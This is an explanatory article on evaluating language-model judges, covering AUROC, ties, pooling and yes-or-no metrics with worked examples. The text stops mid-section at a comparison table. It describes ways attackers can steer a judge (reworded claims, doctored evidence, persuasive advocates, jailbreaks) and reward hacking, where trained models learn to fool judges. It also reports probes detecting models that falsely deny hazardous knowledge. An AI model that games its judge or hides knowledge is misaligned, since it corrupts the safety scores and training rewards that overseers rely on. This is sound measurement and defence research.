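# How reliably language-model judges tell true claims from false ones under attack

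## Judges, claims and attacks

A language-model judge is a program that people use to assess text, built on the same kind of large language model as chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It receives a claim, such as "this answer is correct", and returns a decision or a number. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human assessors are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures mostly counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer. Companies that build language models now use judges to grade their models during training and to estimate how often those models misbehave. Judges make mistakes, and people or other programs can also cause them to. Researchers therefore need to measure both how well a judge separates true claims from false ones without interference and how much of that ability remains under attack.

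### What goes in and what comes out

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the item or items being assessed, C is the context and R is the result. The context consists of instructions, criteria, worked examples and sometimes an earlier conversation. The result may be a number, a label, a ranking or a written explanation. Deciding whether a claim is true involves a single item, which the judge assesses in absolute terms. A judge given two items compares them, and a judge given more ranks them.

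The model's parameters, the numbers fixed during its training, stay the same while it judges. Only the text in C sets the task, so the same model can grade chemistry homework or screen messages for threats, depending on its instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template. It contains a statement that the model is an expert evaluator, a question, a response, and an instruction to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10. A variant adds a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge may lack the relevant fact. Other set-ups add documents from a search, or arguments from people or models that favour one outcome. Headings and separators can mark the parts, but the model processes instructions, claim and evidence together as one sequence of text.

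A judge outputs either a verdict, which is a yes-or-no decision, or a score, which is a graded number. Researchers can use scores to rank claims, or convert them to verdicts with a threshold, for instance by counting 7 and above as "correct". Scores also allow measures of ranking such as AUROC, the chance that a random true claim outscores a random false one, with ties counted as half. An attack can change a score without changing the verdict, as when it raises a bad answer from 3 to 5 and the threshold is 7. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) count an attack on a judge that grades single answers as effective if it raises the score of a poor answer, and they note that this does not necessarily change a decision.

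### Three kinds of claim

A claim is a statement, either true or false, that someone asks the judge to assess. The simplest kind is a factual sentence such as "Mount Kilimanjaro is in Kenya", which is false because the mountain is in Tanzania.

The second kind of claim is about another model's answer. For example, someone asks a model for 15% of 240 and it replies 32. The judge then assesses the claim "this answer is correct", which is false because the answer is 36. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for factual questions, in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect". In principle, the judge then only has to tell whether the two answers match, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

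The third kind is about whether a response meets a criterion. For example, a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account, the chatbot explains, and the claim is "this response is harmful". The chatbot is the target model (or "victim model" in some papers), the model whose outputs the judge assesses. Whether the claim is true depends on the written standard being applied. OpenAI describes using language models as graders to check that a response contains nothing unsafe under the company's policy. A set of criteria is called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the marks combine into a weighted total. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and third, it earns 7 points out of 10.

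### Gold labels and the four outcomes

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, the answers they treat as correct. These labels can come from human annotators, a reference source or a program, and each source can be wrong in its own way. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use a program that compares a model's boxed final answer with the reference solution, so a correct answer outside the box counts as wrong. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, includes texts recorded as written by a human or a machine, so their labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. It also includes politically charged prompts with no agreed right answer, and leaves these out when sorting changes of verdict into improvements and damage. Some researchers use a stronger language model as the gold standard, though a judge that disagrees with such a label may be right.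 *Rubric Dropout* uses this method and warns that the stronger model is not ground truth.

A gold label also depends on the question the judge was asked. Lee and colleagues replace correct references with incorrect ones and instruct the judge to grade against the reference it receives. Their gold labels follow that reference, so a judge that sticks to the real-world fact is marked wrong, although the same behaviour would be correct in a fact-checking test with a forged source. Readers therefore need to know which rule produced the labels to interpret a figure for accuracy under misleading evidence.

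With gold labels in hand, every verdict falls into one of four cells:

| | Judge calls the claim true | Judge calls the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold label: true** | True positive | False negative |
| **Gold label: false** | False positive | True negative |

Two rates follow, one from each row:

True-positive rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

False-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

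Suppose a test contains 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and the judge calls 90 of the true claims and 20 of the false claims true. Its true-positive rate is 0.9 and its false-positive rate is 0.2. It gave the right verdict on 90 + 80 = 170 of 200 claims, or 85%. If the test instead contained 20 true claims and 180 false ones, a judge with the same two rates would give the right verdict on 18 + 144 = 162 claims, or 81%. Plain accuracy thus depends partly on the mixture of claims. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by averaging the judge's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims.

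Neither rate is enough on its own to evaluate a judge. A judge that calls everything true has a perfect true-positive rate and the worst possible false-positive rate. The reverse case, a judge that rejects everything, comes up often in work on attacks. Lyu and colleagues audit their judges by submitting short texts that contain no solution as answers to 471 mathematics problems and recording how often each judge accepts them. Every item in such an audit is negative, so the results fill only the bottom row of the table, and a judge that rejected everything would have a perfect false-positive rate of zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore test most of the judges separately on ordinary answers.

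Conventions differ on which items count as "positive". Tests of truth or correctness usually treat true claims as positive, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepted. Safety work usually treats harmful responses as positive, so a false positive is a harmless response that the judge called harmful. A high false-positive rate therefore indicates a lenient judge in mathematics and a strict one in safety.

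### Ordinary error, random variation and attack

A judge can return a wrong verdict because it lacks the relevant fact, misapplies the instructions or favours long and confident answers. These ordinary errors tend to recur on similar material. Verdicts can also vary at random when the same judge receives the same input more than once. Language models usually pick each word at random, with likelier words picked more often, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness, though repeated runs can still differ. Someone can also cause an error deliberately by choosing or altering what the judge receives.

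Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that a judge gives to a response as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term depends on features of the response, such as its length or how much self-praise it contains. The noise term covers the rest of the variation. Attacks on the response don't require a fourth term, because the attacker picks a response for which the bias is large. A weakness that causes occasional mistakes on ordinary material can cause mistakes almost every time when an attacker selects the material. The sum describes graded quality better than yes-or-no truth, and it does not cover attacks that change only the evidence or the conversation around the response.

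Separating the three sources requires comparing them on the same claims. *Jagged Judges* starts from a verdict given at temperature zero with no pressure. The study then repeats the question ten times, adds meaningless random characters to the instructions, and presents the same two opposing arguments in both orders. None of this gives the judge a reason to change its verdict, so any changes serve as a baseline for the pressure tests. If 5 verdicts in 100 change on plain repetition and 12 change after someone objects, the objection accounts for roughly 7 of the 12. The direction of a change also matters, because a corrupting flip moves the verdict away from the gold label and a corrective flip moves it towards the label. A judge that never changes its verdict may still be wrong every time.

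### Where pressure can enter

Pressure can reach a judge at several points, and each gives the attacker control over something different.

The most direct attack changes the wording of the claim. For example, "Mount Kilimanjaro is in Kenya" can be rewritten as a remark about the crowds on Kenya's Mount Kilimanjaro, so that the falsehood appears only as part of a description. In a fair test, the rewrite must leave the gold label unchanged. A rewrite that changes the meaning produces a new claim, so a different verdict doesn't show that the judge was fooled. *Jagged Judges* avoids paraphrase in its repetition tests because, when a judge applies a detailed policy, a small change in wording can change how the policy applies.

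Attackers can also target the evidence. They leave the claim unchanged but give the judge a doctored encyclopedia passage, a misleading search result or a false reference answer. Relying on sources usually helps a judge when the material is honest, but it can mislead the judge here.

The judge may also hear arguments before it decides. In consultancy, one advocate argues one side. In debate, a second party can contest the first party's arguments. An advocate can mislead a judge with true statements. For example, Kilimanjaro dominates the view from Amboseli, a national park in Kenya, and a judge could take that fact as support for the false claim that the mountain is in Kenya.

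A challenge is a reply to the judge's verdict. For example, after the judge answers "false", someone may express doubt, claim expertise or cite an invented consensus of reviewers. Because the conversation already contains the judge's first answer, the researcher can compare its verdicts on the same item before and after the challenge.

The last way an attack can affect the judge is through the target model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. A jailbreak may make the target model produce text unlike its normal output, and the judge has to decide whether that text is harmful. This can be difficult even if nobody intended to fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) treats the difficulty as a shift in the judge's inputs, and distinguishes shifts that come from the attack,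 the target model and the data.

An attacker can also write text that addresses the judge directly to try to steer its decision. Li and colleagues study this for attackers who control only what they submit, not the judge's instructions.

Which of these routes an attacker can use depends on the setting. A student who submits an essay to an automatic grader controls only the essay. Someone who edits a public web page may control the evidence for thousands of judgements without seeing any of the claims. A user in a live conversation can keep objecting for as long as the system allows.

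### Training rewards and safety measurements

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer earns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A program can work out the reward for a sum but not for medical advice or an essay, so developers often use a judge for those. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the practice to Constitutional AI, which guides training with a fixed set of written principles, and describes a later move towards criteria written for each prompt.

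When a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, its errors can compound. Lyu and colleagues calculate how many rewards a worthless type of answer will collect at the start of training by multiplying three numbers: the answers produced per training step, the share of them that are of that type, and the judge's false-positive rate on it. With 256 answers per step, a share of 2% and a false-positive rate of 50%, that gives 256 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step. Those rewards can make the worthless answer more common, which earns it more rewards. Researchers call the outcome reward hacking, in which the model learns to get higher rewards from the judge without doing the task better. It falls between ordinary error and deliberate attack because no person wrote the misleading text, but the training process selected it for its effect on the judge.

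Developers also use judges to produce the safety scores they report for their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, one language model probed the target model in a simulated situation, and a separate judge, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Mythos 5, scored the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Changing the grader can change the scores, and OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

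The attack success rate against a target model is the share of requests for which an attack is recorded as drawing a harmful response. When a judge does the marking, the rate includes every response the judge labels harmful, even if the label is wrong. A judge that flags harmless responses therefore makes a jailbreak look more powerful than it is, while one that misses harmful responses makes the target model look safer than it is.

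## From a judge's scores to AUROC

AUROC depends on the scores a judge gives to claims, and researchers get those scores in three main ways. They read the probability the judge assigned to its verdict, ask the judge to state a rating, or run the judge many times and count the verdicts. Each method produces a different pattern of ties and extreme values, which can change the AUROC even without an attack.

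### Three sources of scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When a judge must answer YES or NO, the probabilities at that point show how close the decision was. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probability of all the tokens that would express YES, do the same for NO, and compute:

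p(YES) = probability of YES ÷ (probability of YES + probability of NO)

If the YES tokens have a probability of 0.52 and the NO tokens 0.28, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.28) = 0.65. Two claims rarely get exactly the same score, so this method should produce few ties.

The probabilities often cluster near 0 or 1. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini check summaries and factual claims against source texts and answer in JSON, a structured data format. The judge gave its answer a probability above 0.999 on at least 99.4% of the items. Such overconfidence doesn't lower AUROC by itself, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and scores of 0.9991 and 0.9998 rank two claims the same way as 0.2 and 0.7. It does lower AUROC if rounding turns the scores into ties or if the tiny differences between them are noise.

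Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, which probably contributes to the crowding. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to use token probabilities to find out whether judges had come close to answering "conflicting", one of four permitted verdicts. The attempt failed because the required format put the reasoning first, and the verdict token only repeated the answer already settled there.

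Many providers also withhold token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a survey of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. Of the 710 access points that answered a simple request, only 164 (23%) returned token probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If the losing verdict isn't on that list, a researcher knows only that its probability was lower than those shown. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google stopped offering the probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 provided them only with its reasoning switched off. A study that relies on token probabilities may therefore have to leave out some of the strongest commercial judges, or test them in a mode that their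 users don't choose.

Stated ratings work with any model, but models use few of the available values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that when two open-weight models stated their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, about 92% and 94% of the probability among the most likely tokens fell on multiples of five. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidences took at most 12 distinct values, and 92% of them fell on the five most common. The same study used the probabilities of the digits to turn each stated number into a continuous estimate. This produced at least 630 distinct values but raised AUROC by only 0.9 percentage points, so tied ratings had lowered AUROC only slightly. The method also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

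A judge's confidence may refer to its verdict rather than to the truth of the claim. If a judge answers "false" with a confidence of 90 out of 100, the claim's score for truth is 10. Using 90 to rank claims by truth would put a firmly rejected claim near the top.

Running the judge repeatedly on a claim and taking the share of "true" verdicts gives a score without token probabilities or a number stated by the judge. If 13 of 20 runs return "true", the score is 65 out of 100. Twenty runs allow only 21 different scores, and many claims may tie at 0 or 100 because the judge gives the same verdict every time, even when it is wrong. At temperature zero, repeated runs add very little information. Each claim also requires 20 judge calls instead of one.

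### Drawing the ROC curve

Suppose a judge scores eight claims from 0 to 100, with higher scores for claims that it rates as more likely to be true. The four true claims score 65, 55, 45 and 25, and the four false ones score 45, 15, 10 and 5. If every claim at or above the threshold counts as true, a high threshold lets few false claims through but rejects many true ones, and a low threshold does the opposite:

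| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the true-positive rate up the side. It starts at the bottom left, where the judge rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where the judge accepts everything. If a judge guesses at random, its curve follows the diagonal between those corners on average. A perfect judge's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

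AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve reaches a height of 0.50 on the left edge, then slopes up to 0.75 as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 0.25. It slopes because two claims tie at 45 and no threshold can separate them. This stretch has an average height of 0.625, so it adds 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.156 to the area. The curve then rises to 1 and stays there for the remaining 0.75 of the width, which gives a total of 0.906.

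Like balanced accuracy, the curve doesn't depend on the share of true claims in the test. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage for evaluating judges, since test sets often contain few examples of the behaviour that matters most. If the example had ten copies of each false claim, AUROC would still be 0.906, but it would change if the added false claims were harder to spot.

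### Counting pairs and ties

The same number can be found without drawing anything. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area equals the chance that a reader gives a random scan from a sick patient a more suspicious rating than a random scan from a healthy one. For a judge, each true claim is paired with each false claim. A pair earns 1 if the true claim scores higher, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if the false claim scores higher. The average is the AUROC:

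AUROC = (pairs won by the true claim + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of true claims × number of false claims)

The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The true claims at 65 and 55 each score higher than all four false claims, for 8 points in total. The one at 45 ties with one false claim and scores higher than the other three, for 3.5 points. The one at 25 scores lower than one false claim and higher than the other three, for 3 points. The sum is 14.5, so the AUROC is 14.5 ÷ 16 = 0.906.

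Ties matter more when the judge gives only verdicts. If the same judge calls every claim above 30 true, it accepts three of the four true claims and one of the four false ones. Of the 16 pairs, 9 are wins, 6 are ties and 1 is a loss, so AUROC is (9 + 3) ÷ 16 = 0.75. Claims scored 65, 55 and 45 now all get the same verdict, so the differences between them are lost. With only two possible outputs, AUROC always equals balanced accuracy, which here is (0.75 + 0.75) ÷ 2. One paper could therefore report an AUROC of 0.75 from verdicts and another 0.906 from scores for the same judge.

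The rule for ties can change such a result even more. The verdicts would have an AUROC of 9 ÷ 16 = 0.56 if ties counted as losses and 15 ÷ 16 = 0.94 if they counted as wins. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) specifies that equal scores receive their average rank, which has the same effect as counting each tie as half a win.

Hanley and McNeil use real data to show how a coarse scale lowers the measured area. One reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting pairs gave an area of 0.893, whereas a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. They attribute the difference to the coarseness of the scale. Treating the top two ratings as "abnormal" and the other three as "normal" reduces the area to 0.819.

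A finer scale helps only if the extra detail helps distinguish true claims from false ones. Where small differences in a judge's scores rank false claims above true ones, replacing those differences with ties raises AUROC towards 0.5.

### Which claims the attacker changed

An attack lowers AUROC only if it changes the order of true and false claims. Suppose an attacker raises the score of each false claim in the example by 30 points, perhaps by wording it more persuasively, and leaves the true claims alone. The false claims now score 75, 45, 40 and 35. True claims outscore or tie false ones in far fewer pairs, and AUROC drops from 0.906 to 0.531, which is close to guessing. If the attack instead adds 30 points to every claim's score, the order doesn't change and AUROC stays at 0.906. But all eight claims are now above the old threshold of 30, so the judge accepts them all and balanced accuracy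 falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

An attacker may instead want the judge to reject true claims, for instance to get accurate posts removed from a website. The table also includes a case where the attack lowers each true claim's score by 20 points, and a case that combines this with the boost to false claims.

| Attack | Scores of true claims | Scores of false claims | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
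| None | 65, 55, 45, 25 | 45, 15, 10, 5 | 0.906 | 0.75 |
| False claims +30 | 65, 55, 45, 25 | 75, 45, 40, 35 | 0.531 | 0.375 |
| All claims +30 | 95, 85, 75, 55 | 75, 45, 40, 35 | 0.906 | 0.5 |
| True claims −20 | 45, 35, 25, 5 | 45, 15, 10, 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| True claims −20, false claims +30 | 45, 35, 25, 5 | 75, 45, 40, 35 | 0.188 | 0.25 |

A paper therefore has to report whether the attack was applied to true claims, false claims or both. Attacking only the false claims matches a situation in which liars work on their wording and honest people don't. But the attack then becomes a clue to which claims are false. If a judge marks down anything that sounds like a sales pitch, its AUROC may rise under attack even though it is no better at recognising truth. Attacking both groups in the same way removes that clue and tests whether the judge can still tell them apart when they sound alike.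 It can also make an attack look harmless, as in the row where every claim gains 30 points.

A uniform shift is less serious if someone can adjust the threshold. An operator who knows that every claim's score has risen by 30 points can restore a balanced accuracy of 0.75 by moving the threshold from 30 to 60. If only the false claims' scores have risen, no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 0.625.

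Real scales also have limits, and a uniform attack can lower AUROC by pushing scores up against them. If an attack adds 60 points to every claim's score on a scale that stops at 100, three true claims and one false claim all end up at 100. The new ties reduce AUROC from 0.906 to 0.844. Judges whose scores are already clustered near the top are more vulnerable to this.

### Values below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't help to rank the claims, and a lower value means false claims tend to score higher than true ones. In the last row of the table, a true claim outranks a false one in fewer than one pair in five. With few items, a value somewhat below 0.5 can easily be due to chance, and the standard error of AUROC helps to assess this. A value far below 0.5 on many items shows that the scores do separate true claims from false ones, but in the wrong order.

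*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a language model's internal activity. One test set contains answers in which a model denies knowing something hazardous that it has been shown to know. At the deeper of the two layers tested, six of the seven probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on this set. The seventh, trained on part of the same set, reached 0.95. The model's activity therefore contained a usable signal, but the other six probes, which had learned from different kinds of lies, usually scored these lies as less deceptive than honest answers.

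Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.12 into 0.88. This is the right correction if someone mislabelled the classes or entered a "how false is this?" score as if it measured truth. It is a poor defence against an attack, because the reversed score would misrank claims that nobody had attacked. A researcher who reverses a score after seeing the test labels is also using those labels to improve the result.

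### A good ranking at a bad threshold

A detector can rank items well and still fail at the threshold its users have chosen. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the same kind of false denials, treating lies as the positive class. At the model's middle layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.936. The benchmark sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies, so its true-positive rate was zero and its balanced accuracy was at most 0.5.

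Both numbers can be right because the lies mostly scored higher than the honest answers in the same test set, but all of them stayed below a threshold set on different data. The strictness of the threshold also matters. When Al Zami and colleagues set it to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, the same probe still caught only 32% of the lies.

A probe with a low AUROC can still catch most lies at a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, one of the probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested caught 76% of the lies in a set of multiple-choice answers, although its AUROC was only 0.31. It caught so many because it flagged most answers as lies, including an even larger share of the honest ones. Another probe, at a shallower layer, had an AUROC of 0.62 on the same set but caught no lies.

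Two scores can also have similar AUROCs but perform differently at the threshold that matters. Gulati and Wunder consider an operator who can check only a fixed share of a model's answers and starts with those the judge scores lowest. They prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC is a rescaled average of the share of errors caught across every possible amount of checking, from none to all. AUROC therefore gives the share caught when checking 80% of the answers as much weight as the share caught when checking 5%, even if the operator can check only 5%. In one of their tests, Qwen2.5 7B judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. The judge's p(YES) had an AUROC of 0.873, and a probe that read the judge's internal activity had 0.858, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe caught 40% of all errors and p(YES) caught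 31%.

### Pooling different groups

Researchers often combine answers from several target models into one test. Suppose a judge gives model A's true item a score of 80 and its false item 60, and gives model B's true item 50 and its false item 30. The judge ranks the items correctly within each model, so the AUROC for each is 1.0. Pooling the items adds two pairs that compare A with B. A's true item scores higher than B's false item, but B's true item scores lower than A's false item, 50 to 60. Three of the four pairs are ranked correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

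Pooling can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge might give every answer from model A a score of 80 and every answer from model B a score of 30, whether or not the answer is true. Its AUROC is then 0.5 within each model. But if three of A's four answers are true and only one of B's four is, the pooled AUROC is 0.75. The pooled figure is higher only because the judge gives higher scores to the model that is right more often.

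*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines judges that pick the best of several responses to a prompt. Pooling the prompts made the judges' scores look better than they were within a prompt. For GPT-5.2, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.872 across all prompts but 0.701 within a prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 0.587 across prompts and 0.417 within them. These are correlations, not AUROCs, but the cause is similar, since part of the pooled correlation reflects differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

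Replies can also be grouped by wording. In the test by Al Zami and colleagues, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, whereas most honest answers were not. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, almost as high as the probe's 0.936. Among replies that all read "I do not know the answer", the probe's AUROC was 0.779. Much of its success on the full set could therefore have come from recognising denials.

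Attacked and unattacked claims form groups as well. In the running example, the judge's AUROC is 0.906 both without an attack and when an attack adds 30 points to every claim's score. Pooling both versions of every claim lowers the AUROC to 0.836, because some boosted false claims now score higher than unattacked true ones. The pooled figure suits a system that will receive both kinds of claim and apply one threshold to them. Researchers need the separate figures to find out whether the attack has damaged the judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

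### Truth and correctness

Papers use "AUROC" for two measurements. Truth AUROC, used in all the worked examples above, measures how often a true claim scores higher than a false one. Correctness AUROC measures how often the judge is more confident in a correct verdict than in a wrong one. Its positive items are the correct verdicts, including correct rejections of false claims.

Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, use the correctness version, in which an item is positive if the judge's verdict matches the verified answer. They use "AUROC" alone for the AUROC of their proposed score, also called VERA, which they calculate from the judge's internal activity. They name any other score they use, as in "softmax-confidence AUROC" for the probability of the verdict or "verbalized-confidence AUROC" for a stated confidence. Gulati and Wunder also report an AUROC for "correctness", but they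 mean the correctness of the answer being judged, so theirs is a truth AUROC in the sense used here.

The two AUROCs differ on the eight claims. Suppose each score is the judge's probability, in percent, that the claim is true, and the judge calls a claim true if its score is above 50. Its confidence is the score itself for a "true" verdict and 100 minus the score for a "false" one. The judge gets six verdicts right, with confidences of 65, 55, 55, 85, 90 and 95. It wrongly rejects the true claims that scored 45 and 25, with confidences of 55 and 75. Of the 12 pairs of one correct and one wrong verdict, the correct verdict has higher confidence in 7 and ties in 2. Ties count as half, so the correctness AUROC is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.667, compared with a truth AUROC of 0.906 for the same scores.

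Neither measurement shows how often the judge is right. Xu and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter judge on a private auditing task with two main verdicts, "critical" and "non-critical", before training it for the task. The judge gave almost every item the same verdict and was right only 30.4% of the time, yet its VERA score had an AUROC of 0.831. The score helped identify the verdicts likely to be wrong, so an operator could use it to decide what to check, but it didn't make the verdicts usable as they stood.

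The source of the score also affects the AUROC, though no source did best on every task in these results. For the same judge, stated confidence had a correctness AUROC of 0.618 and the token probability of the verdict had 0.628. Qi and colleagues compared these two sources for GPT-4.1-mini on checks used by their company, the job site Indeed. Token probability was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones when the judge checked whether a model's output had attributed facts correctly (0.716 against 0.632). Stated confidence was better when the judge checked whether the output promised too much (0.735 against 0.602). On a public set of news summaries, token probability had a correctness AUROC of only 0.371, which means that wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. A method that asks for five separate lines of reasoning and measures their agreement reached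 0.652 on a sample of the same summaries, at five times the cost.

Attacks complicate correctness AUROC further, because they can change which verdicts are correct. When the false claims in the example gain 30 points, one rises from 45 to 75 and crosses the threshold of 50. The judge now accepts it with a confidence of 75, which leaves five correct verdicts and three wrong ones. Correctness AUROC falls from 0.667 to 0.267, while truth AUROC falls from 0.906 to 0.531. Only the truth figures compare the same two groups before and after the attack, since the correctness groups changed when one verdict went from correct to wrong.

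## Metrics for yes-or-no verdicts

Many judges return only a verdict, and many systems act on the verdict even when the judge also gives a score. Researchers evaluate these verdicts with metrics calculated from four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Some of these metrics change with the share of true claims in the test, even if the judge behaves the same. The choice of metric can therefore determine which of two judges looks better, or how much damage an attack seems to do.

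### Six metrics from four counts

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of accepted claims that really are true:

Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, which papers that use F1 usually call recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a judge needs both to be high. In terms of counts:

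F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For macro-F1, researchers calculate F1 once with true claims as the positive class and once with false claims, then average the results. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones. Youden's J, which William Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, contains the same information on a different scale:

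J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that guesses, or gives every claim the same verdict, has a J of 0, and one that is always wrong has a J of −1. Some papers, including *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, call J "bookmaker informedness".

The judge in the first worked example accepted 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its results on three tests of 200 claims would be:

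| Metric | 20 true, 180 false | 100 true, 100 false | 180 true, 20 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Only balanced accuracy and J stay the same. Precision changes most. With 180 false claims in the test, the judge wrongly accepts 36 of them, twice as many as the true claims it accepts. F1 changes because it includes precision, and it also depends on which class counts as positive. On the test with 20 true claims, F1 is 0.49 if true claims count as positive and 0.88 if false claims do.

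F1 also excludes true negatives. On the test with 180 true claims, a judge that accepted every claim would have a J of 0, but its F1 of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.90 would both be slightly higher than those of the judge in the table.

An operator who has to investigate every warning needs a metric that depends on how common real problems are, because that affects how many warnings will be right. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted 416 errors into records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and asked six judges to find them. The strongest judge flagged faulty records at a rate 0.81 higher than matching correct records, which is J for paired data. Yet only 25% of its warnings would be right if 1% of records contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, warns that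 balanced accuracy can look misleadingly high when positives are rare.

### How judge errors shrink differences between models

Developers often use a judge to compare two models, for instance to find out which one breaks a policy more often. The judge's errors distort each model's measured rate. If a share x of a model's responses really are violations, the judge correctly flags some of those and wrongly flags some of the rest:

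measured rate = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, with violations as the positive class. Rearranging gives:

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × x

The FPR at the start is the same for both models, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one measured rate from the other:

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference = J × true difference

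Collot and colleagues use this result to argue that developers should choose judges by J or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy. A judge with a J of 0.7 turns a real difference of 10 percentage points into a measured difference of 7. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports error rates that give J values of 0.43 and 0.14 for two judges that compared responses from Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 0.14, a 10-point difference shrinks to 1.4 points. A judge with a J of about zero can still flag many errors. When Ghafouri's judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and flagged faulty ones no more often.

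The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows what can happen when they differ. A judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones, so its J is 0.85. An update to a product raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. With equal error rates, the judge would measure a gain of 1.7 points. But if it accepts only 87% of the good answers from the updated version, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, it measures a loss of 0.25 points. Testing more answers would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. An attack can create the same problem if it changes one model's outputs more than another's.

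### Choosing between two judges

Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for safety violations. The test contained 1,000 labelled items, of which 8.3% were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable items wrongly flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
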